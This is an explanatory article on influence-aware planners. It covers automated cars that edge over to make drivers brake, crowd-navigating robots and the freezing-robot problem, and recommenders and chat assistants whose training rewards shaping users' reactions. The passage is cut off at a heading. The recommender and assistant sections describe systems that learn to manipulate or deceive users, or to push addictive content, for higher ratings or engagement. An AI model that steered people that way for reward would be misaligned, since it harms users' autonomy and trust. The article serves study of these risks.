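# Influence-aware driving and other AI systems that steer the people they model

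## How a machine comes to plan through a model of a person

An influence-aware planner is a program that predicts how people will respond to each action it could take, and chooses an action partly to produce a particular response. Researchers in robotics developed the idea for automated cars and other robots that share space with people, and the standard example is a car merging into traffic. Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees, have much the same structure, as do chat assistants trained on their users' ratings.

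An automated car in the right-hand lane of a busy motorway has to move into the left-hand lane, but no gap there is big enough. Its software predicts that if the car edges over the line, the driver coming up behind in the left lane will brake. The car edges over, the driver brakes, and the car moves into the gap that opens. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes this kind of nudging and contrasts it with the common industry assumption that people on the road are disturbances to avoid, like moving obstacles. A car built on that assumption would work out where the other driver was heading, find no gap and stay in its lane.

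Suppose both cars score reaching the left lane at 10, staying in the right lane at 0, and a collision at −100. A planner that predicts the other driver will hold speed whatever the car does compares 0 for staying with −100 for moving over, so it stays. A planner that predicts the driver will brake if the car moves over compares 0 with 10, so it moves over. With the same scores and the same driver, the two planners choose differently only because one prediction depends on the car's own action.

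In symbols, the influence-aware planner chooses the action *a* that maximises

R(a, g(a))

where g(a) is the response it predicts to *a*, and R is the number it gives to the outcome. The action enters twice, once directly and once by way of the person. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, write a fuller version, in which *a* is a whole sequence of steering and acceleration commands and both R and g also depend on where the cars start. They find that earlier methods for influential robots largely share this form and differ in what they put in for g.

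### What goes into the formula

R is the **reward function**, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. For a car, it might add up the distance travelled and the distance kept from other vehicles, with weights that set how much speed counts against safety. Such a rule includes no term for making anybody brake, but the planner may still make someone brake if that leads to a higher-scoring outcome. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) remark in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* that optimising the car's own reward "can implicitly manipulate" the human driver. A designer can also reward an effect on people directly, for instance by rewarding the car when a speeding driver slows down. Sagheb and colleagues point out that, in either case, the robot can plan to influence a person only if its score depends on what the person does and the person is willing to act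 differently because of the robot.

The **human model**, g, predicts what a person will do, given what the system does. Sadigh's version assumes that the driver roughly maximises their own reward function, a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the lane boundaries and to other cars. The weights come from recordings of people in a driving simulator. A leader-follower planner then has the car move first and the modelled driver respond. Other researchers give the modelled person a hidden trait, such as aggressive or defensive driving, that changes with the robot's behaviour. In every version, the planner chooses actions using g's predictions rather than the person's actual responses, so if g is wrong and the driver does not brake, the car gets −100 instead of the predicted 10.

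The **horizon** is the number of steps ahead over which the system counts rewards. Edging over brings the car closer to another vehicle straight away, and the gap opens only a moment later. A myopic planner, with a horizon of one short step, would count the penalty for getting closer but not the reward from the gap. A system with a short horizon can still influence people, however. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which is rewarded at the first click, while only a system that looks further ahead would register the trust lost later.

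Finally, influence has to be measured against a **baseline**, an alternative course of events. The driver in the left lane braked, but perhaps the traffic ahead was slowing and the driver would have braked anyway. Influence is the difference between what a person does or wants when the system acts and what they would have done or wanted under a stated baseline, so the answer can change with the baseline. One could compare the merge with a world in which the automated car was never on that road, one in which it kept to its lane, or one in which it did whatever it had planned to do before. These comparisons can give different results. For example, if the automated car had been holding up a queue in the right-hand lane, removing it altogether might have put other cars in the left-hand driver's way or taken them out of it.

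### The same form in a feed and a chat assistant

For a recommender, *a* is the choice of posts and their order, g predicts how the user will react, and R assigns each reaction a value to the platform. The social network X has published enough of its code to show g and R as separate steps. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 version. For each request, it gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, narrowed them down, and used a neural network to predict how likely the user was to reply to, repost, like, or otherwise react to each remaining post. It then multiplied each probability by a weight (13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost, 0.5 for a like) and ranked the posts by the sum. Li and Gao call the predictions, which correspond to g, a forecasting task, and the weights, which correspond to R, the platform's judgment.

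Changing the weights can reverse the order of two posts even when the predictions about the user stay the same. Suppose one post has a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, and another has no chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like. Under the 2023 weights, they score 0.32 and 0.20. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0. If the like weight stays at 0.5, the scores become 0.15 and 0.20, and the second post ranks higher. Meta says its own ranking works in a similar way. Its systems predict, among other things, how likely a person is to comment on a post, and combine the predictions into a "relevance score".

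Much of this is ordinary service, such as showing cooking videos to someone who likes them. But R may be just as high when the system exploits a person's weakness as when it finds out what they want. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example. A user prefers either comedy or drama, and watches anything that matches that preference as well as anything addictive. The recommender scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. It can get a perfect score by learning the user's taste and catering to it, or by showing everyone addictive content without learning anyone's taste.

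What g must predict also depends on the horizon. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, observe that recommenders have traditionally been myopic, aiming at what users want now, and that platforms increasingly optimise for long-term engagement. A myopic recommender needs g to predict the next click, while one with a longer horizon also needs g to predict how today's posts will change later clicks.

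With a chat assistant, *a* is the reply, g is the user's reaction to it, and R is the rating, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a training loop in which a developer collects rated conversations with the current model, trains it to give more replies like those that earned approval and fewer like those that earned disapproval, and repeats the process with the new model. The formula fits the assistant more loosely than it fits the car. Nobody writes down a g, and the assistant need not compare candidate replies by their predicted ratings before it answers. The optimisation happens during training, and whatever the system has learned about people's reactions is stored in its weights. R(a, g(a)) therefore describes what the training favours, and may be a poor description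 of anything the assistant computes.

An AI system has an influence incentive when it scores higher by influencing people than by leaving them alone. Williams and colleagues trace this incentive to reinforcement learning itself, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If the reward comes from a person, the system can collect more of it by influencing that person. The incentive can exist even if nobody deliberately built a model of people into the system.

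### Affecting people, predicting the effect, and acting for its sake

Cars constantly affect other drivers, "whether the car is aware of it or not", as Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) write in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. An automated car that brakes unnecessarily will annoy the people behind it and send some of them into the next lane, even if its software has no model of them.

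Prediction adds something, but a machine can predict what a person will do without using the prediction to choose its own action. Suppose a car slows down for its exit, and its software correctly predicts that the driver behind will pull out and overtake. The prediction plays no part in the choice, because the car would take the exit whether or not anybody overtook.

The merging car is different because it edges over to make the driver brake. Under a test from Ward and colleagues, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. If the driver in the left lane were certain to brake anyway, the car could wait for the gap and lose nothing, so the braking was the reason for edging over. In the exit case, a car that kept its speed would miss its turning even if the driver behind were certain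 to overtake it, so the overtaking was a side effect.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, notes that the law can also treat a side effect as intended, "obliquely", if it was extremely likely to follow from the action. By that standard, the car leaving at its exit may well have intended the overtaking. This wider notion could be the right one for settling blame, but an engineer needs the narrower one to find out whether the car would behave differently if the human response no longer added to its reward.

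An assistant with no explicit model of a person might still act for the sake of an effect. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts from a legal account on which a person intends a result if they want it, believe the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This account doesn't require planning. Reward can stand in for wanting, and training makes acts that tend to produce the reward more likely. Belief is the weak point, and the paper concedes that it may be stretching the word. Ward and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a behavioural version of their test for intention, which looks at how the system adapts when the outcome becomes guaranteed. This version matches the original only if the system adapts optimally to such changes, and real systems may not.

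### Two definitions of influence

Sagheb and colleagues define influence for robots. A policy, in their terms, is a rule that takes what an agent has seen so far and returns its next action. The robot starts with some initial policy and the human with a baseline policy. A new robot policy is influential if

1. it has a higher expected total reward than the robot's initial policy, and
2. the human follows a policy different from their baseline when interacting with it.

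People behave differently near a robot in many ways, and the reward condition is meant to screen out changes that are irrelevant to the robot. It does so imperfectly because, as written, the two conditions can be met for unrelated reasons. For example, if a car scores higher because it has a better route, and a driver alongside slows down to stare at it, both conditions hold. The paper's abstract describes the change as intentional, which the formal definition does not require.

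Carroll and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, define influence on what a person values. They write the person's reward function as R_θ, where θ stands for whatever in the person's state of mind affects how they evaluate outcomes, and they let θ change over time. If the system always did nothing, θ would still follow some course, with some probability for each possible course. They call this the natural reward evolution. A system's policy π influences the reward if it changes those probabilities:

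P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | do nothing)

Reward influence does not require the system to gain by it. Carroll and colleagues separately say that an objective creates an incentive for reward influence if every policy that is optimal for that objective changes the course of θ.

Now take the merge again. The automated car does better than it would have done by keeping to its lane, and the driver brakes where they would otherwise have held their speed. On Sagheb's definition that is influence, provided "policy" means how the driver behaves in this encounter. (A very strict reader could object that the driver had one rule all along, "brake if someone cuts in", and that only the input to the rule changed. Sagheb and colleagues clearly mean to include such cases, because they use merges of this kind as their running example.)

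An automated car that merges can make a driver brake without changing what the driver values. Suppose the driver gets 1 point for holding speed, 0 for braking, and −100 for a collision. When the lane is clear, the driver scores higher by holding speed. When a car is halfway across the line, holding speed means a collision, so the driver scores higher by braking. On Carroll's definition, the merge did not influence the driver's reward function if, at every point in time, it is what it would have been had the automated car done nothing.

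How reliable that verdict is depends on two choices. The first is what counts as doing nothing at motorway speed, where even letting go of the controls has consequences. Carroll and colleagues assume that a do-nothing policy exists, but admit that it can be hard to define in practice; for recommenders, the 2022 paper approximated it with a feed of randomly chosen items. The second is what to include in θ. It can cover beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because existing methods for learning a person's reward function from their behaviour tend not to separate them. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief alone should generally not count as a change of reward, but they don't settle where to draw the line. A driver who brakes and forgets about it has the same reward function as before, but it may have changed if the driver spends the next ten miles furious at automated cars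 and would now give up a little safety to keep one out of the lane.

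## Robots that stop because they expect nobody to make room

The simplest way to keep a robot from planning to influence anybody is to have it predict people's movements as though it weren't there. The robot forecasts where everyone is going, treats those forecasts as fixed, and looks for a path between the people. Many planners for robots in crowds worked this way when Trautman and Krause (2010) described the **freezing robot problem** in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the planner finds every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

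Suppose six people are walking near a robot's planned path, and its software gives each of them a 0.8 probability of leaving the path clear. If they move independently, the probability that all six leave it clear is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, so a planner that requires 0.9 will reject the path. With twenty people, the probability is about 0.01. Now suppose the software predicts that people will step aside a little for the robot, which raises each person's probability to 0.99. The probability that all six leave the path clear is then about 0.94, so the planner accepts it.

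### Why better prediction does not cure it

One might think that the robot only needs sharper forecasts. Several research groups tried this, either by modelling individual walkers in more detail or by capping the uncertainty in the forecasts. Trautman and Krause thought that neither had much to do with the problem, and Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, sets out the argument in full. The planner looks for the robot path f_R with the lowest expected cost,

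J(f_R) = ∫ c(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ) p(f₁, …, fₙ | z) df

where f₁ to fₙ are the paths of the n people, z is everything the sensors have recorded so far, and c adds up the length of the robot's path and penalties for collisions. The forecast p does not contain f_R, so nothing the robot does can change it.

If the planner knew exactly where everyone would walk, the integral would reduce to c(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ) with the true paths filled in. The cost of the best remaining path would still rise as the crowd grew, because the floor has a fixed area and each extra person uses up some of it. In the example with six people, perfect knowledge would replace every 0.8 with a 0 or a 1. The path would still be clear only 26% of the time, and the robot would know it was blocked the other 74%. Trautman adds that uncertainty can only make matters worse. That is true on average, because a planner that doesn't know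 the paths has to pick one route for all cases instead of fitting its route to each.

A robot that treats people's paths as fixed can have trouble even in a sparse crowd. If a few people are walking shoulder to shoulder, it has to go all the way round them, even if they would let it through.

In this argument, a "perfect" forecast gives the exact paths people would take whatever the robot did. The argument does not apply to a perfect forecast of how people would respond to an approaching robot, because that forecast would include their stepping aside.

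### Interacting Gaussian processes

Trautman considers two ways to include that dependence. One is to predict people's paths given the robot's path, which is the g(a) of the influence-aware planner. He rejects a version in which everybody gives way, because it assumes that the robot can fully control the crowd and would make the robot "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous. His objection applies only to that particular g, since a forecast that depends on the robot's path can also predict that somebody won't move.

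The other way is to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict all the paths together. Trautman and Krause did this with a model called **interacting Gaussian processes**.

1. Each person, and the robot, gets a Gaussian process, which here is a probability distribution over whole paths. Recorded tracks determine how straight and smooth the paths tend to be. Each new sighting narrows the distribution, and a known destination enters as if it were a sighting at the end of the path.
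2. The model links these distributions. For every pair of walkers at every time step, it multiplies the joint probability by 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between the two, h is a safety margin and α is the strength of the repulsion. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two are in the same place, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at 3h. Sets of paths in which people collide become very unlikely, and sets in which everyone bends a little remain likely.
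3. The software draws many sets of paths, taking one path per walker from the separate distributions, and weights each set by the product of these factors.
4. It looks for the most probable set, and the robot takes the next step of its own path in that set.
5. New sightings arrive, and the process starts again.

The robot has no separate reward function because its destination is part of its own Gaussian process. Both the robot's path and other people's paths bend. If somebody keeps walking straight, new sightings gradually outweigh the assumption that they will cooperate, and the robot goes around them. However, a wrong forecast of who will yield can do harm before then.

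### The cafeteria study

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reports 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to travel six metres through a 20-square-metre area between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. The area usually held between five and thirty people. Signs at the doors warned them about a robot and filming, but they received no other instructions. The researchers had built the robot up to roughly the shape of a human torso and given it a tablet for a face and a sun hat, because people had hardly noticed an earlier, smaller version. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, but the planners received data only on the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

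The study compared five ways of steering:

| Steering | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative planner | 126 | 63% |
| Interacting Gaussian processes | 89 | 28% |
| The same, with several possible destinations per person | 108 | 19% |
| Reactive planner | 80 | none |
| Human with a remote control | 85 | none |

The noncooperative planner also considered several destinations per person, but it assumed that nobody would react to the robot. The reactive planner steered the robot straight towards the goal and adjusted only its speed, up to 0.3 metres per second. A run counted as unsafe if an operator walking nearby had to stop the robot. He did so when it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision.

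The plain interacting model forecast where each person was heading more crudely than the noncooperative planner did, but it was still safer. That supports Trautman and Krause's claim that the link between people and robot matters more than the quality of the individual forecasts. The size of the gap is less certain, because the noncooperative planner happened to face denser crowds. The study's counts for each band of crowd density allow a rough adjustment. If the two interacting planners had kept their own failure rates in each band but faced the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds, about 42% and 32% of their runs would have been unsafe. The better of them would then have been unsafe about half as often as the noncooperative planner, rather than less than a third as often, as in the raw figures. These estimates are also uncertain, because some bands contain only a handful of runs. Above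 0.8 people per square metre, nearly shoulder to shoulder, none of the three planners was reliably safe.

The interacting planner with several destinations was nearly as quick as the human drivers at most densities. The noncooperative planner was fairly quick when it finished, but it tended to finish only when the crowd had left an opening. The reactive planner came closest to literally freezing, because above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin out.

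Trautman and colleagues say the noncooperative planner failed because it kept the robot close to the walls to avoid people, and the robot could not steer precisely enough there. In an open space, it might have made long detours and hit nothing. The researchers acknowledge that the operator's presence a few metres away probably changed how people behaved. Trautman, who had helped design the interacting planners, was the operator in every run and had to judge when a collision was imminent.

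### The same problem in traffic

Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, apply the argument to cars, where the extreme case is a car that freezes at a merge.

Their planner, also called INTERACT, starts with five rough manoeuvres, such as an early lane change or a slow continuation in the same lane. For each one, it uses a prediction model to forecast how the surrounding traffic would respond over the next few seconds. It then adjusts the steering and acceleration within each manoeuvre while holding that forecast fixed, penalising large departures from the original manoeuvre, and picks the plan with the highest score. This is R(a, g(a)) again, with g computed for five values of *a*. The researchers assume that other drivers react mainly to the kind of manoeuvre a car is making, so small adjustments should not change the response much.

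On thirty simulated lane changes, INTERACT scored 89.07 out of 100. The best earlier planner in the comparison scored 84.53, and PDM-Closed, which assumes other cars will hold their current speed and direction, scored 61.55. Predicting reactions explains only part of the 27-point lead over PDM-Closed. When Distelzweig and colleagues gave INTERACT the same constant-velocity assumption and changed nothing else, its score fell by only 3.79 points. With a learned forecast that did not depend on the car's plan, it fell by 4.36, mostly because the car covered less of its route. Even then the car did not freeze, and its score for adequate progress stayed at 100. On a set of difficult but less interactive scenarios, the forecast that ignored the car's plan scored 0.14 points higher than the one that used it.

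A planner can also rely too heavily on its forecasts. Without the penalty for straying, INTERACT gained 4.0 points of progress on the difficult scenarios but lost 6.3 on a measure of whether it kept enough time to avoid a collision, because it relied on reactions the model had predicted for a different path. All of these results come from simulation, which may make a planner that counts on others to yield look better than it is. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, found that simulated pedestrians gave way too readily. One of their planners had no collisions in a simulator but came dangerously close to people in 17% of trials against recordings of a real crowd.

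Robotaxis on public roads have a related problem. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company had been making its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars become disruptive. In November 2026 a Waymo on a Californian freeway edged towards a gap beside patrol cars that were holding back traffic, then hesitated, and the officers closed the gap, according to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. These reports do not establish what the software had predicted, and a robotaxi may stall for reasons unrelated to predicting people. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, describes 23 Waymos stuck behind a van in San Francisco, apparently because a double solid line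 kept them from passing it.

### Expecting room and seeking it

Any robot among people influences them in a trivial sense, since people walk round even a parked robot when they would otherwise have gone straight on. The freezing argument shows only that a planner needs to *expect* people to make room, so its forecast has to include their doing so. A planner can do this without *seeking* room, which means choosing an action in order to make people move.

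Before the cafeteria study, Trautman tested the interacting model against video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. He gave the planner the same start and destination as a real person in the video and ran it alongside the recording. The people in the recording had made room for that person but could not respond to the robot, so any gain from the model could not have come from influencing them. Over ten runs, the planner's paths averaged 370 pixels, against 378 for the real pedestrians and 403 for a noncooperative planner. Early in the runs, the interacting planner was already planning to go through openings that had not yet formed.

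A robot that expects people to make room can still freeze if it searches poorly for paths. In 181 short trials on recordings from the same dataset, Trautman and Patel compared two ways of searching for the best set of paths under one interacting model. The robot's path was more than 25% longer than the human's in 1% of trials with an improved search and in 62% with simple random sampling, which also produced the familiar freezing behaviour. The model allowed for cooperation in both cases, but random sampling rarely found the sets of paths in which people cooperated.

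In these recordings, though, a real pedestrian had already gotten people to move. In the cafeteria, the robot had to do this itself by advancing, and Trautman and colleagues credit its safety partly to the cooperation this drew from the crowd. By Ward and colleagues' test for intention, the robot was still not necessarily seeking that cooperation. It would usually have kept advancing even if people had been certain to make room anyway, because that is how it gets to its destination. The merging car, by contrast, edges over to make the driver brake.

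Seeking is therefore most likely to matter in lane changes, since drivers in a full lane may have no reason to open a gap until somebody starts to move in. INTERACT's 4.36 points are the closest available measurement, but they combine the benefit of a more accurate forecast for whichever manoeuvre the car makes with the benefit of choosing a manoeuvre for the response it will produce. A comparison could separate the two by choosing the manoeuvre using forecasts that ignore the car's plan, then refining it using the forecast of how drivers would respond to it. Distelzweig and colleagues did not run that comparison.

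A robot can also do neither and wait, as the reactive planner did in the cafeteria. That planner was always safe, and it got across once enough people had left. Designers who keep a robot's forecasts independent of its actions to guard against manipulation may have to accept the same delay. On a motorway at rush hour, a car that waits for a gap may miss its exit.

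## A car that plans on other drivers braking

To open a gap on purpose, a car must predict how the driver in the next lane will respond to each move it could make, then search for the move with the best predicted result. Dorsa Sadigh, Shankar Sastry, Sanjit Seshia and Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, combined prediction and search in their 2016 paper on autonomous cars. In their lane-change example, a car that treats the other driver as a moving obstacle plans conservatively and merges behind, while one that expects the driver to brake merges in front.

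*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes the method at length. *Planning for Cars that Coordinate with People* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combines it with a second method for finding out what kind of driver the car has met.

### Why the planner cuts in

Suppose cutting in is worth +5 to the car if the driver brakes and −100 if the driver doesn't, and waiting is worth 0. For the driver, braking is worth −3 and a crash is worth −100.

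| Car | Driver | Car's payoff | Driver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in | Brakes | +5 | −3 |
| Cuts in | Holds speed | −100 | −100 |
| Waits | Holds speed | 0 | 0 |

The planner first predicts how the driver will respond to each move. If the car cuts in, the driver loses 3 by braking or 100 by holding speed, so the planner predicts braking. If the car waits, the driver loses nothing by holding speed, so it predicts no braking. The car gets +5 by cutting in and 0 by waiting, so it cuts in.

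The planner uses the driver's loss of 3 to predict what the driver will do, but never subtracts it from the car's +5. The car will cut in as long as the driver loses less by braking than by crashing. If a lorry were close behind and braking meant a loss of 60, the driver would still brake and the car would still cut in, even though their combined result would fall from a gain of 2 to a loss of 55.

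### Learning what a driver wants

Real drivers don't come with a table of payoffs. Sadigh and colleagues estimated them by **inverse reinforcement learning**, which starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. They wrote the driver's reward at each moment as a weighted sum of five features:

- distance from the edges of the road
- distance from the middle of the lane
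- speed, compared with the speed limit
- how well the car's heading follows the road
- closeness to the other car, with a penalty that reaches further along that car's direction of travel than to its sides.

The researchers chose the features by hand, and the software learned the weights. It assumed that people usually, but not always, pick courses of action that score well:

P(u_H) = exp(R_H(u_H)) / ∫ exp(R_H(u)) du

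Here u_H is a sequence of steering and pedal commands, and R_H is the driver's total reward for that sequence. The integral sums the same quantity over every sequence the driver could have chosen. The best weights are those that make the recorded driving most probable.

For example, suppose a driver can either brake or hold speed when a car moves in. Braking scores 0, and holding speed scores the weight on speed minus the weight on closeness. If the driver braked in nine of ten recordings, the best-fitting weights give braking a probability of 0.9. The weight on closeness then exceeds the weight on speed by ln 9, or about 2.2. If the driver had braked in 99 of 100 recordings, the difference would be about 4.6.

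The recordings came from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes, so they show how that person responded to cars that would not react in return. The planner needs this kind of data because its modelled driver also takes the car's plan as fixed. But the recordings can't show how people drive once they realise that the other car will react to them. The planner also had to use one person's weights to model every driver.

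### Letting the car move first

In real traffic, drivers react to each other. Sadigh gives several reasons why a car can't plan by treating the encounter as a game in which neither player knows the other's reward function. Solving such a game takes too much computation even when each player has only a few discrete moves, and no known method handled continuous steering and braking. The game may also have several equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing only their own, and it is unclear which one to select. People also don't seem to solve games when they drive.

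The planner uses a leader-follower approximation instead. The modelled driver takes the car's plan u_R as given and chooses the best response:

u_H\*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)

The car then chooses its plan knowing what that response will be:

u_R\* = the u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H\*(u_R))

The second line again has the form R(a, g(a)), where g is the driver's own optimisation. Engineers would call this an underactuated system, because the car controls its own movements directly and the driver's only indirectly. The car also ignores the randomness that the learning step allowed for, and plans for only the driver's single best response.

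The modelled driver knows everything the car will do over the next few steps. Sadigh justifies this assumption by arguing that a person can roughly extrapolate the car's course over such a short time. The modelled driver also never tries to influence the car. A real driver might speed up to close the gap, expecting the car to back off, but the modelled driver speeds up only if that is the best response to a car that will move over regardless. Sadigh concedes that the model would fail in adversarial situations, but expects it to be good enough for everyday driving.

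In a follow-up, *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), the modelled driver reacts at each step to the car's current action. The model also predicts a range of responses with a probability for each, which allows for drivers who don't behave exactly as modelled.

### Searching for the best plan

For each plan it considers, the car has to solve a second optimisation to find the driver's response. Trying plans one at a time would take too long, so the software works out how the car's reward would change if it altered the plan slightly, and shifts the plan in whichever direction helps. This rate of change, or gradient, has two parts:

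dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H\*/∂u_R)

The first part is the direct effect of the car's own movement. The second is the indirect effect through the driver. Its last factor, how the driver's best response changes with the car's plan, is hard to calculate because there is no formula for the best response.

Sadigh gets around this with implicit differentiation. At the driver's best response, no small change in the driver's actions would raise the driver's reward, so ∂R_H/∂u_H = 0. That has to remain true when the car's plan changes. Differentiating the condition with respect to u_R and rearranging gives

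∂u_H\*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ (∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R)

Suppose the car chooses only how far to edge over, *a*, and the driver chooses only how hard to brake, *b*. The driver's reward is −b² − (a − b)², because the driver dislikes braking and also dislikes braking too little for the distance the car has edged over. The formula gives −(2)/(−4) = ½, so the driver brakes half a unit harder for each unit the car edges over. Let the car's reward be 4b − a², so that it gains when the driver brakes and loses by getting close. The direct part of the gradient is −2a, and the part through the driver's braking is 4 × ½ = 2. The planner therefore edges over until a = 1, where the two parts cancel. Without the second part, it would stay at a = 0.

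The search stops at a plan that no small change would improve, which isn't always the best plan available. The car carries out only the first step of the plan, observes where both cars are, and plans again. If the other driver hasn't braked, the car accounts for that in its next plan but still uses the same model of the driver.

Sadigh says the planner runs in close to real time for one car and one driver. Heavier traffic is harder to plan for, and the survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) still identifies the computation needed to solve one optimisation inside another as a drawback of the approach.

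### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner on ten people who had each been driving for at least two years. The participants used a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road from above. In the control condition, the automated car's reward was much like the one learned for human drivers, so the car tried to go fast and avoid collisions. In the experimental condition, the researchers added a term that rewarded the car for having a particular effect on the other driver.

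| Added reward | What the car did | Drivers' response, compared with the control condition |
|---|---|---|
| The driver going slowly | Merged in front | Drove more slowly |
| The driver being further left, or further right | Blocked two lanes | Moved towards the rewarded side |
| The driver crossing an intersection first | Backed up slightly | Went first more often |

All of these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Drivers did not respond exactly as the model predicted. In the first scenario, for example, they slowed down when the car merged, but their speeds didn't follow the model's curve.

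The researchers specified only the effect they wanted, and the planner found manoeuvres that produced it. The software has no concept of signalling, even though backing up looks like a polite signal. Backing up presumably works in the model because it takes the car away from the other driver's path, which lowers the modelled driver's penalty for closeness and makes going ahead the best response.

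Sadigh and colleagues report that the car also merges in front of a driver just to reach its own goal faster. This result matters more for ordinary cars, because few manufacturers would design a car to slow other drivers down, but any of them might reward a car for reaching its destination.

The study shows that the car could influence drivers in a chosen direction even with an imperfect model of them. Because the two conditions differed in what the car was rewarded for, the results don't show how much time a car saves by influencing people. The study measured the drivers' speed, their position and who crossed first, which don't show how it felt to be influenced. People may also brake differently on a real road, where a crash could hurt someone. Sadigh lists the simple simulator and the restriction to one human driver among the main limitations.

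### Clearing a lane to fit more cars on the road

In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, Lazar, Sadigh and colleagues use the same planner to benefit traffic as a whole. Automated cars can follow one another closely, in a formation called a platoon. This saves space only where one automated car is directly behind another, so mixing them with human-driven cars wastes road. The researchers' scheme has three phases.

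1. Automated cars move into the lanes assigned to them, counting on human drivers to slow down and let them in.
2. In any lane meant only for automated cars, each one checks for a human driver behind it. If it finds one, it slows down until the driver gets impatient and moves to the lane on the right.
3. In the remaining mixed lane, automated cars change places until they can form platoons.

In one realistic case, a car is 4 metres long, the usual gap is 30 metres, and the gap between two automated cars is 11 metres. The best arrangement then fits up to about 20% more cars on the road than an even, random mix. By the paper's formulas, this gain peaks when about 60% of the cars are automated and disappears when all or none are. Under a standard formula for congestion, 20% more capacity would cut the delay from a given amount of traffic by about half.

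Everyone on the road could benefit from shorter delays, including the drivers who had to move. But those drivers are worse off at first, because the automated cars slow them down and push them out of the left-hand lanes. The evidence so far comes from a simulated two-lane road with 20 vehicles. The human drivers were simulated using the learned reward function, so they were bound to respond much as the planner predicted. Even in this simulation, each automated car could model its influence on only one driver at a time, because the computation was so heavy.

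### Testing a driver's reactions

A car can also influence a driver in order to learn what type of driver they are. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), the car keeps a probability for each type, such as attentive or distracted, and earns a reward for becoming more certain. Suppose the car gives each of these two types a probability of 0.5. If it stays in its lane, both types will hold their speed, and the car learns nothing. If it edges toward the driver's lane, an attentive driver brakes with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.1. Seeing the driver brake raises the probability of "attentive" from 0.5 to 0.9. The planner weighs this gain in certainty against the car's usual rewards, including the one for avoiding collisions.

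The researchers tried it on eight people in the simulator, who either watched the road or played a game on a phone. The car edged into their lane, braked in front of them or crept into an intersection. It identified both attentive and distracted drivers more accurately than a car that only watched. When drivers were distracted, it stopped edging over and went back to its own lane.

The information from probing is useful to the car and may keep a distracted driver out of a collision. But an attentive driver gets an unnecessary scare, or at least has to brake so that the car can check whether they are paying attention. Sadigh and colleagues say that how readily people would accept such probing needs further study. Probing occasionally helps the other driver by accident. In one simulation, the car slowed down and moved aside to test whether a driver beside it intended to merge. The driver merged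 sooner than they would have otherwise, although the car was not rewarded for helping.

Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, use probing to decide which drivers to influence. Their automated car is in front of a driver who would like to go faster, on a road with a quicker lane to the left. A car that only watches will tend to conclude that the driver wants to match the speed of the car in front, because it only sees the driver travelling at that speed. Their planner alternates five seconds of watching with five seconds of actions chosen to test its current estimate. After 50 seconds, it estimated the driver's preferred speed at 23.56 metres per second, while the car that only watched estimated 19.86. The true value was 25.

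If the estimate exceeds a cutoff such as 23, the automated car waits for a wide gap in the left-hand lane and slows down in front of the driver, who then changes lane. Wang and colleagues intend this partly to benefit the driver, since they say many people stay in a slower lane out of habit unless something blocks them. A simulated driver with a fixed preferred speed will be better off in the faster lane, but a real driver might be staying to the right because their exit is coming up, which the planner doesn't account for.

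### Persuading a driver to yield

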